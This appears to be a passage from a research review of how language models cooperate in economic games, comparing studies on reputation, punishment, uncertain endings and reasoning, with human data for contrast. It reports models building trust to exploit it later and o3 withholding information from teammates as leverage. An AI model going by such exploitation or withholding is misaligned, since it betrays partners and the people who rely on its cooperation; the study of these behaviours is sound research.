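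Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come closer to a real reversal in ranking. Sonnet leads by 5 points in round 9 and trails by 25 in round 10. Its drop is probably real, but its earlier lead could easily be due to chance. Still, two models with nearly the same overall score, 69.0% and 71.5%, can behave quite differently in round 10, when retaliation is no longer possible.

The 25 models each played between 56 and 616 cooperation games. The paper states in its notes on the final round that each model played only 7 to 20 games, but the percentages fit the larger numbers. For example, 56.9% is 41 games out of 72, and no whole number of games out of 7 gives that rate. If the games were independent, Claude Opus 4.6's final-round rate would be between about 45% and 68%, with a 95% margin of error, and Gemini 3 Pro's would be below about 6%.

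Differences between the models' opponents are a bigger problem for the overall ranking. The nine most advanced models played only against scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the other sixteen also played against one another. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the previous rounds, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, whose own overall cooperation rate was 39.8%. Both models mostly cooperate after a partner cooperates and rarely do so after a partner defects. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus and responded as it did in its own games, its rate would have been about 14 points higher. That would account for nearly half of the 32-point gap between the two models, though the estimate is rough because a model's own moves also influence how its opponents play.

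The Claude and Gemini results in the last round don't have this problem to the same degree, because both models faced scripted opponents. However, playing each game once against each opponent should have given all nine advanced models the same number of games, but their totals range from 56 to 90. Some models may therefore have faced a friendlier mix of opponents than others.

Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperates to build trust that it later exploits. He allows that the Claude models may instead not be applying backward induction. This explanation fits the table at least as well, because Claude Opus 4.6 plays round 10 much as it plays round 9. Gemini's pattern earns the most points against a scripted tit-for-tat partner. Telling Claude in round 10 that its partner can no longer respond would help separate the two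 explanations for its behavior. Affonso planned to vary the story and the players' goals but did not do so at scale.

### An uncertain end

Many real relationships have no announced last round. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments in which models knew only the chance that the game would end after each round. Each tournament had 24 players, most of them scripted. Over five phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

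The payoffs match Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma. The table shows a player's expected earnings against a partner who plays grim trigger, a strategy that never forgives a defection. These earnings are calculated without the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds per game. The last two columns give the models' actual cooperation rates, in per cent, against all their opponents.

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
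|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 76.8 | 87.1 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 95.7 |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating once defection had the higher payoff, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than before. GPT-4o mini's lead grew from 2 points to 93, but the ranking didn't change because it had the higher cooperation rate at all three settings. An older pair of models showed a milder version of the same pattern. When the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63.1% to 47.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed near 80%.

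The models' ranking by survival did reverse when the game's chance of ending rose. With a 10% chance, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three and Gemini stayed at two. With a 75% chance, Gemini reached 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini died out. GPT-4o mini's one-copy lead at 10% is weak evidence that it ranks higher there, especially since Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

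The mix of opponents also changed as strategies spread or disappeared, which makes the tournaments harder to compare. But this probably can't explain the contrast at 75%, because about three quarters of the moves in that tournament were opening moves, which a model makes before seeing its partner act. GPT-4o mini made only 194 decisions before it disappeared, but a rate of 95.7% leaves little doubt about its tendency.

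404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* brought these results to a wider audience. According to the article, Gemini mentioned how many rounds were left, but no model was given that number. The headline also refers to Gemini and ChatGPT in general, while Payne and Alloui-Cros tested only two small OpenAI models and two of Google's faster, cheaper ones. Newer models have since replaced all four.

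Affonso also tested the two newer models, in games announced in advance to last ten rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of decisions and GPT-4o mini in 50.3%. In the other study, the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, which also gives about ten rounds on average, and both models cooperated in more than 85% of decisions. The known end may partly explain the difference, but the two studies also used different opponents, and Affonso's scores average over ten games. An experiment that changed only the sentence about the game's length could measure the effect of a known end.

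### The same partner or a new one

Players also cannot retaliate if they never knowingly meet the same partner twice. In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept one partner for 100 rounds and in 28.5% when their partners changed. Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models a similar game in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*.

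Most of the models did not follow the human pattern. Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama did the opposite and cooperated more when partners changed. Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones. Google's Gemma's rate fell slightly, from 93% to 88%, and Falcon's stayed above 87% in both conditions. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round.

The slopes therefore differ between models, and between models and people. Phi cooperated less than people did when the partner was fixed and more when partners changed, which is nominally a reversal. The ranking of Qwen, Gemma and Phi did not change.

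Relying on any of these differences would be risky. Each model played 100 rounds per condition, which amounts to one long game, and Gao and Raffo report no significance tests. The conditions also differed in what the players could see, not only in the partner. With a fixed partner, both players saw the history of the game. In the other condition, the model received no history of its opponent's moves and played against an agent without memory. Phi may have cooperated more in that condition only because it had no record of past defections to respond to.

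Qwen's perfect score may be due to how the prompt presented the moves. The prompt called cooperation "Blue" and defection "Yellow", and it listed blue first, so a model that always picked the first option would look like a perfect cooperator in both conditions. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the names of the moves alone could produce constant cooperation in larger Qwen models, so Gao and Raffo's experiment needs to be repeated with the colours swapped.

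### A partner's record

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested how models treat a stranger when they know how that stranger has treated others. They used single rounds, whereas CoopEval's reputation games ran over many. They showed each model its partner's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short history that matched the score. In half of the trials, they also told the model that its own choice would go on the public record.

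These results are for two groups of small open models and are not broken down by model. The first group contains three models trained to reason before answering (Qwen3-8B, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think). The second contains two ordinary instruction-following models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives cooperation rates and the differences between them in percentage points.

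| Measure | Reasoning group | Instruction-following group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with no reputation information | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| Increase from low-scoring to high-scoring partners | 53.2 | 37.2 |
| Increase when the choice is public | 11.6 | 3.9 |

The reasoning group responded more strongly to both the length of the game and facts about the partner. These figures don't establish that the two groups' ranking reverses, and they can't establish a reversal between any two models. In the public goods games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning models mostly contributed less than the other models, but here the reasoning group cooperated three times as often at baseline. Anyone claiming that reasoning generally makes models selfish would have to explain both results.

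In another part of the same study, each model played 30-round games against scripted partners, some generous and some designed to take more than their share. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 points more with the generous partners, but the difference was 53 points for Qwen, 33 for DeepSeek and only 2 for Olmo. If reputation affected the three models as unevenly, the group's average increase of 53 points would poorly describe at least one of them.

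Jung and colleagues also tested a reminder that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game, without changing the payoffs or the number of rounds. With the reminder, Qwen cooperated 80 points more with generous partners than with exploitative ones, a gain of 27 points over its own result without it. The gain looks like 51 points in the study's summary table because the table compares Qwen's result with the average for all three reasoning models without the reminder. Llama, the only instruction-following model that received the reminder, showed no improvement. The two models seem to differ in slope here too, but a fair comparison would need both models' scores with and without the reminder.

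### A partner who decides alike

Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told nine models how similar they were to their partner, with scores from 0% to 100%, rather than how the partner had treated others. A high score could matter even though defecting earns more whatever the partner does. If two players usually make the same choice, one that cooperates is more likely to have a partner that cooperates too.

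The study turns this idea into a formula. Let *b* be the probability that the partner changes its move whenever the player does. With CoopEval's payoffs, two defectors earn 1 point each. A defector who switches to cooperation gets 2 points if the partner also switches and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is 2*b*, which is more than 1 when *b* is above 50%. Starting from mutual cooperation, a player who switches to defection expects 3 − 2*b*, which is less than the 2 points from cooperating, again when *b* is above 50%. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the player's choice doesn't cause the partner's. A player who counts only what its own move causes will defect at any similarity score.

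GPT-5.4 mini did exactly that. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated once the score reached a point between 60% and 80%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

GPT-4o cooperates more than all six of those models at 0% similarity and less than all six at 100%. When similarity isn't mentioned, GPT-4o ranks first, as it did in CoopEval's baseline. The researchers collected only ten answers per model at each score, but chance is unlikely to produce the same reversal against all six models.

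Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved differently again. Its cooperation peaked at 70% when the similarity score was 80%, then fell to zero at higher scores. With a prompt that described the score as a test result, its cooperation instead rose steadily with similarity and was generally high at scores of 60% and above. At 100% similarity, Claude would therefore tie with GPT-5.4 mini at the bottom of the ranking under the first prompt, but rank well above it under the second.

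Models also responded to scores that carried no information. Even when the prompt described the score as the result of comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, Gemini and Claude cooperated more as the score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma gave these scores less weight than the others, and they still sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

The researchers then replaced the invented scores with real ones, based on how often five of the models gave the same answers to test questions. With scores from a test of moral reasoning, the models' average payoff was 1.728 points, which corresponds to cooperating in 73% of decisions. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge on which the models' answers often differed, the average was 1.016 points, which corresponds to cooperating in about 2% of decisions.

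## Why would one rule move two models by different amounts?

Two models may respond differently to a rule because they choose their moves in different ways. One model may also understand the rule better, carry out its decisions more reliably, or reason for longer before it acts. Researchers can't tell from a cooperation score which of these caused the difference, so they have to vary each one separately to find out.

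### Different ways of deciding

In Seyedin and colleagues' game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6. The manager has 10 punishment tokens, and each removes 3 from its target, so one player can lose up to 30.

Suppose the manager is a computer program outside the group. With a probability *p* that the players know, it takes 30 tokens from any player who contributes less than 20. Keeping everything gains 13.6 tokens and costs 30*p* on average, so contributing everything is the better choice when

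30 × *p* > 13.6, or *p* > 0.453

A player who maximises its expected earnings gives nothing below that probability and 20 tokens above it. It never gives an amount in between, because a small shortfall loses it as many tokens as a large one. The threshold stays the same if the manager instead takes 1.5 tokens for each token withheld. Rewards for full contributors, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the threshold.

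Unlike this payoff maximiser, an unconditional giver contributes 10 tokens whatever the manager does. It contributes 10 tokens more than the maximiser when there is no manager, and 10 fewer when there is a 60% chance of punishment. Their ranking reverses although neither has changed how it decides. Both average 10 tokens over the two conditions, so the main effect of the model is zero and the whole difference between them is an interaction between model and condition. Seyedin and colleagues' cooperation rate would not show the reversal, because the maximiser would go from 0% to 100% while the giver stayed at 100%.

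A conditional cooperator contributes as much as the others do. Suppose it gives 10 tokens in the first round and then matches the others' average from the round before, ignoring the manager. The table shows what each type contributes after the first round, assuming for now that the manager can punish everyone who falls short.

| Player | With copies, no manager | With copies, manager | With four maximisers, no manager | With four maximisers, manager |
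|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximiser | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Unconditional giver | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

When the conditional cooperator plays copies of itself, it behaves just like the unconditional giver. When it plays maximisers, it behaves like them, so a researcher would probably conclude that it responds to punishment, although it is only responding to partners who respond to punishment.

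In the real game, the manager has only 10 punishment tokens for the whole group. If it divides them equally, two players who keep everything lose 15 each, which is more than the 13.6 they each gained. Three players lose only 10 each, so even certain punishment no longer deters them. If all five keep everything, each loses 6, and a player who switched to contributing would be worse off. If all five contribute, nobody has a reason to switch, because anyone who keeps everything alone loses 30. Copies of one maximising model could settle on either outcome, depending on what they expect in the first round. Two runs with the same model and the same manager could therefore produce cooperation rates of 0% and 100%.

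The manager could deter everyone with the same 10 tokens by announcing an order and punishing only the first agent in that order that withheld. Agent 1 would face the full penalty if it withheld, so it contributes. Agent 2 can foresee this, so it contributes too, and the same reasoning applies to the rest. This rule would work best on models that reason several steps ahead.

The experiments by Seyedin and colleagues differ from this example because the manager is one of the five players and pays for the punishment. Spending 10 tokens to punish a worker who then raises its contribution from 0 to 20 brings the manager an extra 6.4 tokens a round, so the punishment pays for itself after two rounds. It can't pay for itself in a known last round, so a manager who maximised its own earnings wouldn't punish then. When copies of one model fill both roles, the group's score depends on how the model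 reacts to threats and on whether it carries them out. The workers also may not have known the size of the threat, since the abbreviated prompt in the appendix mentions a manager who can punish, but not how much.

A scripted manager would remove these problems. Researchers could announce a probability of punishment, raise it in steps from 0 to 1, and separately vary how much scripted partners contribute. A maximiser's contribution would jump near 0.45, an unconditional giver's would stay flat, and a conditional cooperator's would change only with its partners' contributions. The researchers could then reduce the damage from 3 tokens to 2, which raises the threshold to 0.68. The jump should move to the new threshold if the model is comparing payoffs, but stay near 0.45 if it is reacting to the word "punishment", which is a real possibility given how much Teo's results depended on the sanction's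 name.

Real models are unlikely to match one type exactly. GPT-4o gave about 10 tokens with or without messages, like the unconditional giver, but about 15 in groups with a manager.

### How easy a rule is to use

Two models that make decisions the same way can still respond differently to a rule if only one of them works out what it implies. Tewolde suggests this as a possible reason why contracts and mediators did better than reputation in CoopEval, and calls it "strategic legibility". A contract states how each move changes the payoffs. With a mediator, the final decision is only whether to delegate. With reputation, a player has to read a list of past games, predict from it what the new partner will do, and decide how to respond.

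The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Under reputation, 58% of decisions included doubts about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other institution. Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation tended to work better when players saw fewer past rounds, perhaps because the models handle long histories poorly. Models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet, which is hard to explain if they were interpreting the record sensibly.

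Other results don't fit. Reputation worked better when the chance of another round was lower, although a good record is then worth less and the history is no easier to read. In the stag hunt, where players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperator, GPT-4o averaged a perfect 5.000 points under the simpler version of reputation and 3.528 with contracts. Qwen3-30B also averaged 3.528 with contracts, slightly below its score with no institution. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models, which would mean the easiest institution depends on the model.

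GPT-4o's choices also show that understanding a rule isn't always enough for a model to choose the best move. It sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as the best choice but still assigned some probability to the other move to "stay unpredictable". A clearer explanation of the mediator would probably not have changed that decision. The judge model that sorted the reasoning almost never found signs that a player had misunderstood the rules, but it was looking for expressed confusion, so it would not have counted a model that confidently misread a history.

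The main difficulty is that contracts and reputation differ in their incentives as well as their complexity. Under a good contract, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, while under reputation it earns more only if future partners reward it. A player who understood both institutions perfectly might therefore sign the contract and cooperate under it, but defect under reputation.

A fair test would give both institutions equally clear incentives. Researchers could script the partners in the reputation game to cooperate only with players who had cooperated in their last round, and make sure cooperating was the best reply. Some models would be told this rule in a sentence, while others would have to infer it from the histories. If understanding is the problem, being told the rule should raise cooperation, most of all among the models that had responded least. Researchers could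 also make contracts harder to read by describing the payments in several linked clauses instead of a payoff table. Before each model plays, they could ask what it would earn from particular moves. If a model answers correctly but still doesn't cooperate, misunderstanding the payoffs isn't the explanation.

### Unable or unwilling

A model can understand a rule and still fail to act on it, either because it won't help or because it makes mistakes along the way. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate these causes. Their task isn't a social dilemma, since a player gains nothing by refusing to help.

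Ten copies of one model worked in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each began with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to complete, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks without limit or cost, and a sender kept its own copy. Each task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, but the prompt told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that asked for everything, sent everything and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks.

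The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software sent all the necessary requests, and the models decided whether to answer them. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the models decided what to ask for and when to submit. A model that does badly in the first condition is probably unwilling to share, and one that does badly in the second is probably struggling with the work.

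They also tested two remedies, a protocol and an incentive. The protocol was an instruction to request everything needed, send whatever others had requested, and submit tasks as soon as possible. The incentive paid $1,000 for each piece sent. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204. The baseline figures are averages over five runs.

| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Protocol | Incentive |
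|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did almost as well as the program when the software answered its requests, but completed few tasks when it had to do the sharing. A keyword search found language about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of the notes o3 wrote to itself. Paying the sender for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output. The payment did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shared readily but completed only 26% of the possible tasks even when every request got an answer.

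As a result, o3 overtook Flash. Flash completed 62 tasks to o3's 34 at baseline, but 68 to o3's 100 with the incentive. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either condition. Flash stayed ahead of o3 with the protocol. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini overtook Claude with the protocol, but their baselines are less certain. Another table in the paper, which doesn't name the condition, lists 156 tasks per run for DeepSeek and 115 for Claude.

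Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that struggle with the work, while incentives help models that are unwilling to share. This explanation fits DeepSeek and o3 better than the other models. They class GPT-5 mini as unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than the incentive did. They also class o3-mini as unwilling, but it answered 95% of requests at baseline, and only 0.1% of its notes contained withholding language.

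The test itself may be at fault. Automating the requests should make the work easier, but o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. Its agents still answered 77% of requests, but they submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, down from 95%. The extra messages may have overwhelmed them. Automating submission as well would give a purer measure of willingness. The protocol also combines both remedies by telling agents to send information and how to get it. Researchers could split it into one instruction about sharing and another about requesting and submitting, then test each with and without the payment.

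A third change, hiding the other agents' revenues, raised GPT-4.1 mini's output by 114% from a low baseline and lowered Claude's by 15%, though Claude's results varied widely. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparing revenues makes some models competitive. But they also removed each agent's record of its own earlier notes in this condition, which could explain some of the difference.

### Reasoning before acting

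Models that reason at length before answering might be better at detecting the advantage of defecting, and should also detect when a rule has removed it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from each of four developers. Each model played every game 100 times, in single rounds. The table includes the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another who has no say. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model's result, then the reasoning model's, in per cent.

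| Models | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

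The reasoning version was less cooperative in all twelve comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-V3 already cooperated so rarely that its rate could hardly fall further, while Claude's rate had room to fall a long way but did not. In the dictator game, Claude gave less than DeepSeek without reasoning and more with it, and this reversal is too large to be chance with 100 trials each.

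Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, since developers train the two models differently. Li and Shirado therefore also tested GPT-4o on its own, changing only the prompt. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% when they had it work through 15 steps first. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore have added a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

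Li and Shirado also measured how often models would pay to punish someone who had treated a third player badly. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. With reasoning, Gemini fell from 100% to 81%, but DeepSeek rose from 95% to 100% and Claude also punished more. The effect of reasoning could therefore depend on who enforces the rules. A model that calculates its earnings should respond well to an outside manager with a credible penalty. But groups made up entirely of o1, or of Gemini with reasoning, may do badly when enforcement depends on players who volunteer to pay for it.

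The models also influenced one another. In ten-round public goods games, groups of four GPT-4o copies earned an average of 3,932 points and groups of four o1 copies earned 740. When Li and Shirado put both models in the same groups, GPT-4o gave less over time and o1 gave more. A model's reasoning therefore also affects its partners' scores.

CoopEval, a year later, found that recent models without reasoning defect too. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on reasoning written by earlier models. Even before CoopEval, DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had cooperated in only 3 of 100 choices. The two studies are also harder to compare because GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas but only about half of CoopEval's. CoopEval used neutral labels and gave the models a selfish goal, which may have lowered cooperation for every model.

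CoopEval included two recent non-reasoning models, but Qwen3-30B was still instructed to reason in its reply, so only Gemini 3 Flash had to answer without reasoning. Gemini's average earnings with and without reasoning differed by at most 0.09 on the rescaled measure, under every institution and with none, while different models were often several times further apart. Reasoning therefore explains little of how earnings respond to institutions, at least for Gemini.

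A more direct test would use the scripted manager and have one model play at several reasoning settings. If reasoning turns a giver into a payoff maximiser, it should lower contributions when the chance of punishment is below 45% and raise them when the chance is higher. If reasoning only makes the model less generous, contributions should fall at every probability.

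## Can a baseline score predict behaviour elsewhere?

A baseline score can predict some of a player's behaviour elsewhere, but there is little evidence that it predicts how the player will respond to a new rule. The most detailed test with language models predicts how well teams of agents write reports, rather than how they respond to a new rule. In a large experiment with people in 16 cities, groups that contributed more at baseline responded neither more nor less to punishment.

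### The case for a stable disposition

There is good evidence that people behave somewhat predictably from one setting to another. In 2014, Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand described a "cooperative phenotype", meaning that people who pay to benefit others in one economic game tend to do so in other games. These differences between people seem to last for months and possibly years, and choices in the laboratory correlate with helping outside it. Some of the links between games are disputed. Peysakhovich and colleagues found that giving in the dictator game strongly predicted cooperation in social dilemmas, but Carlsson and colleagues did not.

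Models could also have stable dispositions, because a model's parameters stay the same from one game to the next. A tendency to share that comes from training should therefore appear in more than one game. The rankings in CoopEval were fairly similar under repetition, mediation and contracts, but not under reputation.

Games are also quick to run. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), a set of six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, while a single run of a realistic team project took 10.4 minutes. About 20 repetitions were enough to estimate a model's average behaviour. Because the games take so little time, even a rough forecast from them would be useful.

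### From games to scientific reports

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 models with publicly available weights, from 12 families and with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model played these six games, normally in two groups of five and 50 times per game:

- **Weakest link:** Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10, and earns twice the lowest effort in either group minus its own effort.
- **Common pool:** Each player takes 0 to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. The remainder triples and all players share it equally.
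- **Common pool with sanctions:** Players can then pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group.
- **Collective risk:** The ten players have to contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds, or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.
- **O-ring production:** Each player withdraws 0 to 10 units from a shared stock to do its part of a job. A team's output depends on the product of its members' parts, so one player who does nothing reduces it to zero.
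- **Public goods:** Each player divides ten tokens between itself, its own group and a pool for both groups.

The researchers then gave the same models a science project. Four teams of two or three agents took turns to prepare a data set, model it, evaluate the results and write a report, all on one shared budget. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. The 17,388 runs covered 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions.

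The table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when a model's game score was one standard deviation higher. The estimates control for the other game scores, model size, whether the model was a reasoning version, and benchmark scores for following instructions, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Game and measure | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link, effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
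| Common pool, tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (unclear) |
| Common pool with sanctions, tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Collective risk, contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring, units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods, given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a measurable property that general ability can't fully explain. The table suggests that the games capture something the benchmarks miss, but not that more cooperative models write better reports. In the four weakest-link, common-pool and public goods games, the cooperative choice is clearly effort, restraint or generosity. Across those games and three grades, more cooperative play went with a better grade in four cases and a worse one in seven. For example, models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate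 and less complete reports.

Only the O-ring score has a sizeable effect with the same sign for all three grades, but it is hard to interpret. The job succeeds only if each team's output is at least 50. The output is 23 if every player withdraws 5 units and 54 if every player withdraws 6. A single slope can't distinguish a model that does too little by withdrawing 4 units from one that wastes the stock by withdrawing 8.

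The two largest numbers in the table should also be treated with caution, because taking tokens with sanctions and taking them without sanctions are similar behaviours, and their separate effects are hard to estimate. A model one standard deviation higher on both would score only 0.13 higher on quality, because the two effects nearly cancel out. When the researchers estimated the game scores first and their relationship with the grades afterwards, the effects on quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

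The uncertainty is probably greater than the paper reports. Each model has one score per game, so the scores vary only across 41 models. The analysis uses eleven characteristics of those models to explain the grades, but it treats the 3,473 results as independent, even though results from the same model may be alike for reasons those characteristics don't capture.

The researchers also didn't hold out any models to test their equations. The equations account for 29% to 53% of the variation in the grades, but the researchers fitted them to those same grades, and the figures include the effects of the benchmarks and working conditions. Kumar and colleagues call their finding a "predictive association", which is weaker than a successful forecast for a new model.

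The study also does not test whether a baseline score predicts behaviour when the rules change. The researchers varied the budget, the size of the teams and whether agents could see the budget, but their analysis assumes that each change affects every model's grade equally. The grades measure output rather than cooperation.

The common-pool game with sanctions comes closest to such a test, because it measures how much a model changes what it takes in response to an institution. On average, models took about half a token more when sanctions were available. The increase may not be due to sanctions alone, since in the prompt for that version eight people shared the remainder instead of ten. Kumar and colleagues write that models which responded to sanctions produced more accurate and complete reports, but the positive numbers in the table mean that models which kept taking tokens despite the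 sanctions did better on both grades.

### Three kinds of prediction

A claim that a baseline score "predicts behaviour" could mean any of three things:

- **Scores correlate across games.** Models that cooperate more in one baseline game also cooperate more in another.
- **The score predicts the level under an institution.** Models that cooperate more at baseline also cooperate more when, for example, punishment is available.
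- **The score predicts the response to an institution.** The baseline shows which models punishment will change most.

Scores can correlate across games even if the baseline says nothing about the response. The cooperation rates below, in per cent, are invented.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, baseline | Public goods, baseline | Public goods, punishment | Change with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
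| A | 25 | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 75 | +25 |

Scores in the two baseline games correlate at 0.98, so a researcher could reasonably say that these models have a stable disposition. The public goods baseline also correlates at 0.77 with cooperation under punishment, but at zero with the change in cooperation that punishment produces. Punishment adds 30 points to the least cooperative model's score and 5 to the second least cooperative model's, which reverses their order.

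The correlation of 0.77 looks impressive partly because a model's level under punishment is its baseline plus the change. Even if the changes have nothing to do with the baselines, the two levels will correlate:

correlation = *s*(baseline) / √(*s*(baseline)² + *s*(change)²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation across models. In the invented data it is 11.2 for the baselines and 9.4 for the changes, which gives 0.77. The baseline predicts the level under a rule well when models respond to that rule in similar ways, and less well the more their responses differ.

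A correlation across games isn't always evidence of a disposition either. Several small models in the study by Kumar and colleagues chose numbers near the top of the range whatever the game. They took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool, which looks selfish, and chose an effort of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game, which looks cooperative. In the collective-risk game they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round, when 1 each would have been enough. A habit of picking high numbers would make these scores correlate even if the models had no concern for the group.

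### Punishment in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured the response to punishment directly by having 1,120 university students in 16 cities play the same public goods game with and without punishment. The rules matched those for Fehr and Gächter's stable groups, except that each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target.

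The table shows the average contribution in the four cities with the highest baselines and the four with the lowest. The numbers in brackets are ranks among all 16 cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 11.5 (1) | 17.7 (2) | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 (2) | 10.9 (12) | +0.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 (3) | 12.9 (10) | +2.4 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 (4) | 16.7 (3) | +6.6 |
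| Nottingham | 6.9 (13) | 15.0 (5) | +8.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 (14) | 5.7 (16) | −0.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 (15) | 7.1 (14) | +1.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 (16) | 14.1 (8) | +9.2 |

The order of the cities changed considerably when punishment was allowed. Melbourne was 5.7 tokens behind Dnipropetrovsk without punishment and 3.2 ahead with it. Boston rose from joint seventh to first, with an average of 18.0 tokens. The gap between the highest and lowest cities nearly doubled, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3. In five cities, including Athens, punishment did not change contributions by a statistically significant amount.

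Calculations from the 16 published averages show that a city's baseline score is a poor predictor of both its score in the other condition and the change between the two. The rank correlation between the conditions is 0.31, and 47 of the 119 pairs of cities without tied baselines swap places. The correlation between a city's baseline and its change is −0.09. The baseline predicts the score in the other condition poorly because the changes vary almost twice as much as the baselines.

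A forecaster could predict each city's contribution with punishment from the other fifteen cities' results in two ways. The first ignores the city's baseline and uses the other cities' average contribution with punishment. The second adds the other cities' average gain from punishment to the city's own baseline. Both methods miss by 3.3 tokens on average, but using the baseline helps with the most extreme city and reduces the largest miss from 7.6 tokens to 5.3.

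How people used punishment was a much better guide. Students punished people who had contributed less than they had, and in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. The more antisocial punishment there was in a city, the less its students contributed when punishment was available (a rank correlation of −0.90) and the less punishment raised contributions (−0.76). Revenge is one likely motive for antisocial punishment, because people who had been punished in one period tended to punish generous players in the next.

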